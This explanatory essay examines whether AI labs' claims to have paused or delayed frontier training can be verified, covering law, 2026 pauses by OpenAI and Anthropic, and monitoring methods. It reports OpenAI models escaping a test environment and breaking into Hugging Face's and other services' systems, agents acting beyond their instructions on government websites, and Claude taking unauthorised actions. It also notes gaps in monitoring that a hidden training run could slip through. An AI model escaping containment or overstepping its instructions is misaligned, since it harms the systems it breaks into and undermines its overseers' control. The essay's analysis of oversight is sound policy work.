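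A frontier run occupies many employees for months, which makes exposure more likely. If 200 of them know about it and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling a reporter within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But employees share an employer, contracts and loyalties, so their decisions are not independent, and the true figure could be much lower. Leaks can also come too late to be useful, as the Arrakis leak did.

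Knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime, so Altman's sworn denial to the Senate deserves more trust than the one at MIT. The oath is a stronger reason to trust his claim that OpenAI was not then training the model than his claim that it had no plans to, because to prosecute him over the second claim, a prosecutor would have had to prove what he was planning.

Commercial law also covers some false statements. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair, deceptive, untrue or misleading advertising", as the law firm Steptoe explains. These rules apply most easily to claims that persuade people to buy something, so they fit an advertisement better than an answer to a question at a university event. Securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about matters important to their decisions, and a false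 statement about the next flagship model could qualify. This law also covers private companies, though they have fewer investors, who can often ask for information directly. A forecast such as "won't for some time" would be harder to challenge under any of these laws than a claim about the present.

California has since passed a law aimed more directly at AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under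 the circumstances.

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets out the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers, and only if the state's Attorney General sues. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost of a false statement is $100,000. That is trivial for a company that raises billions, so the law probably deters lies mainly through the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

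SB 53 would probably not have applied to Altman's remark even if the Act had been in force and the remark false. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). "We are not training GPT-5" is about a schedule, not a risk of that kind. A developer that said it had stopped a run because the model might help someone build a weapon would be much more exposed under the Act. This gives companies a slightly perverse reason to announce a delay without explaining it.

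The Act's whistleblower protection has a similar limit. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. An employee who knew only that the company had lied about its training schedule might not qualify.

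### What an unverified statement can still do

A declaration can have practical effects even when a false one would carry no penalty. It can correct an error, as OpenAI's first denial did in the draft of the pause letter. It also leaves a public record that people can compare with what the company does later. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, sets AI executives' statements beside their companies' later actions. One entry pairs a promise that Anthropic would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". Campaigners have a motive to pick the most damaging pairs, and ControlAI paraphrases the promise, so the original wording is worth checking. Such comparisons can still make companies more careful about what they say.

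A declaration of restraint that nobody can check works better when it is specific. Reporters could tell when to ask again from the six-month limit Altman gave the Senate, but not from his phrase "for some time". A journalist or senator who hears such a declaration can make it much more useful by asking which models it covers and when it expires.

A declaration can also weaken a demand for regulation, or satisfy it without a new rule, because people may see less need to stop the leading developer if it says it isn't training its next model. Altman's reply to Hawley made a six-month pause look partly redundant for OpenAI, though Booker still concluded that nobody was pausing. A company can benefit from such a reply whether or not it is true, so a legislator inclined to drop a demand because of one has good reason to ask for evidence first.

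## The training pauses of 2026 and what outsiders could check

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused or postponed particular kinds of training. They gave far more detail than Altman had in 2023 about what had stopped, for how long and why, but outsiders still had to take the companies' word for most of it.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, which had already ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and several other services. Separately, early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness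 Framework, its internal safety policy. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers better and extend its automated monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold after the two-week pause, while staff ran smaller training jobs and tests to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not mention any halt to pretraining.

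Pausing RL fitted the stated reasons because RL, unlike pretraining, may let a model run code and use tools, which gives it a chance to break into something. The pause also left OpenAI free to keep pretraining larger models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, gives 28 August as the day the large run restarted, ten days after the company announced that the run was on hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI said the large run had resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not publish the results that the run had needed to achieve.

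Forlini called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, something Altman had told the Senate in 2023 would one day be necessary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, so the choice was not entirely free. A rule written in advance is better evidence of restraint than a remark made in answer to a question, because people can compare the rule with what the company does. Here they could do so only in part, since OpenAI ran the tests, assigned the rating and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

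OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. Its statement gave no date for resuming. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*).

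Anthropic had also slowed some work after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused training in some environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were "a good first step", but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

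### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the companies wanted the labs to slow down together. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier. The signatories wrote that these tools did not yet exist and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

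In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman responded favourably and also spoke to OpenAI's staff that month about slowing down alongside other labs.

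On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits".

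Until someone sets a numerical limit, the proposal does not restrain anyone, including OpenAI. That is a little harsh as a criticism of an opening proposal, and Altman and Brockman did suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on the same day that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that training produces. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic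 Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

He did consider six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how far the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities and got a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was a slight underestimate. The postponement is probably so short because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run in January can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. If so, Anthropic also loses less than six weeks of progress, and the delay is a weaker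 signal than its length suggests.

Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless.

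Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), arguing that critics should also count the company's other sacrifices, especially the transfer of researchers to safety work. This is a good point, because even though a company can reverse a transfer, the researchers are not improving the next model while it lasts. But investors did not seem to think the company was giving up much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

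Anthropic's record is another reason for caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, originally required it to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026, which Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described as a major shift in its philosophy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* summed up the reasoning: a pause is pointless when everybody else is racing ahead. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, although many people had taken the promise as binding.

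*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the change, concluded that Anthropic would now "decide what they think is right and then do it". The November delay fits that description. It went beyond what the company had promised, but no published rule obliges Anthropic to do it again. Dave Karpf had objected to this kind of discretion in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

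### How the declarations compare

| | Altman, April 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Training GPT-5 | RL on the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned RL run | Pretraining the next model |
| **Duration** | "For some time" | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| **Reason** | None given | Security incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | Better security and alignment |
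| **Condition for resuming** | None | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| **Cost to the company** | None apparent | "Great cost and delays", with no total | Lost time and more than 100 staff moved |
| **Evidence** | Altman's word | OpenAI's account, though outsiders knew of the incident | Amodei's account |

The 2026 declarations are better than Altman's 2023 statement on almost every point. A reporter can ask Anthropic in January whether the run has started, and could ask OpenAI in August what was delaying the largest run. The stated conditions are still loose, because each company decides whether it has met them.

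OpenAI probably did make a real sacrifice. It estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a trained model) being monitored. But it gave no figure for what it lost through the pause itself, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up.

It is unclear whether anyone independent has confirmed either delay. Forlini and Rojas both attribute the news to the companies. Hugging Face could confirm that it had been attacked, which supports OpenAI's reason for pausing, but it could not see what OpenAI's training clusters did afterwards.

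In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development and said there would need to be a credible way to show that labs had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One critic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Better verification would help settle disagreements about sincerity, since people would have less need to guess at motives.

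### Reporting duties

A government can start by requiring developers to report their large training runs. President Biden did this in an executive order of 30 October 2023, six months after Altman's remark. Companies had to tell the federal government about current or planned training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, companies have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

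An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and the threshold of 10²⁶ in 29 days.

Neither rule was designed to verify a pause. A developer that reports nothing may be training nothing or hiding a run. Reporting duties replace a vague question about "GPT-5" with an exact one about the number of computing operations, and they attach a legal penalty to a false answer. But a company that reports a planned run in November and starts it in January may not have given officials any proof of what it did in between.

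### Outside evaluators

Someone with access to a company's records could look for that proof. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could read logs of which jobs ran on a cluster and ask the engineers why a run had not started.

Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators would judge for themselves whether a company's safety practices are adequate and verify that those practices "operate as described". A delay that a company announces for safety reasons arguably counts as such a practice. Lifland had serious disagreements with the essay but supported this part.

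This kind of access would suit Anthropic's delay well. The company has already published the dates, so an evaluator who confirmed that the run did not begin before January would reveal little to competitors.

The public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the company cannot decide what the evaluator publishes. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, evaluators will also see only the systems that participating companies choose to show them.

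### Monitoring chips and data centres

Inspectors would have to track the hardware to check a claim without relying on what a company chooses to show. Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company announcements to estimate the power capacity of the biggest ones, partly from the cooling equipment visible on their roofs and grounds. Outsiders can learn from this that a data centre exists and roughly how many chips it could run, but not what the chips are calculating.

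Proving that a lab is not training a model is much harder than proving that it is. One leaked log can expose a secret run, but to rule one out, an inspector has to account for every cluster large enough to hold it, including those the lab rents from cloud companies or uses abroad. If a lab has 500,000 chips like those in the earlier example and inspectors can vouch for 90% of them, the other 50,000 could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks, more than three times what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

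Inspectors must then tell training apart from ordinary use, but a chip does much the same arithmetic when training a model as when answering customers' questions. Inspectors can usually recognise pretraining from network traffic, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer. RL is harder to recognise because the model spends much of a run producing attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. OpenAI's pause would therefore have been harder to verify from the outside than Anthropic's.

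In a more thorough method, the developer logs what its chips do, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the work on a trusted machine. If 1% of the entries are false, a check of 300 entries has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The method cannot detect work on chips missing from the log, so it depends on a complete inventory. The inspector also needs a way to repeat the calculations without taking the developer's secrets.

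Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Combining several would make cheating harder, since a lab would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attack.

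Even perfect monitoring would not be enough without a definition of which training runs are forbidden. OpenAI renamed Orion, and Anthropic could improve its current model at length and truthfully say that it had not started the next one. A limit on computing operations avoids the problem of names, but it has to count everything that goes into a model, including RL and the training of any earlier model it builds on. Otherwise a lab can divide one large run into several small ones. The limit would also need to fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

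The perplexity limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would set the line by what a model can do, which is closer to what people worry about. However, a lab can measure a model's perplexity only after some training, so such a limit is better suited to stopping a run partway than to preventing it from starting. It could also miss abilities that a model gains from RL without getting better at predicting text.

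A narrower claim is easier to check. Anthropic could name the cluster it has set aside for its next pretraining run and let an embedded evaluator record what happens there until January. The evaluator could not rule out a run elsewhere. But a second run of that size would need tens of thousands of chips and many of the same engineers, so someone with an employee's access would have a fair chance of noticing it.
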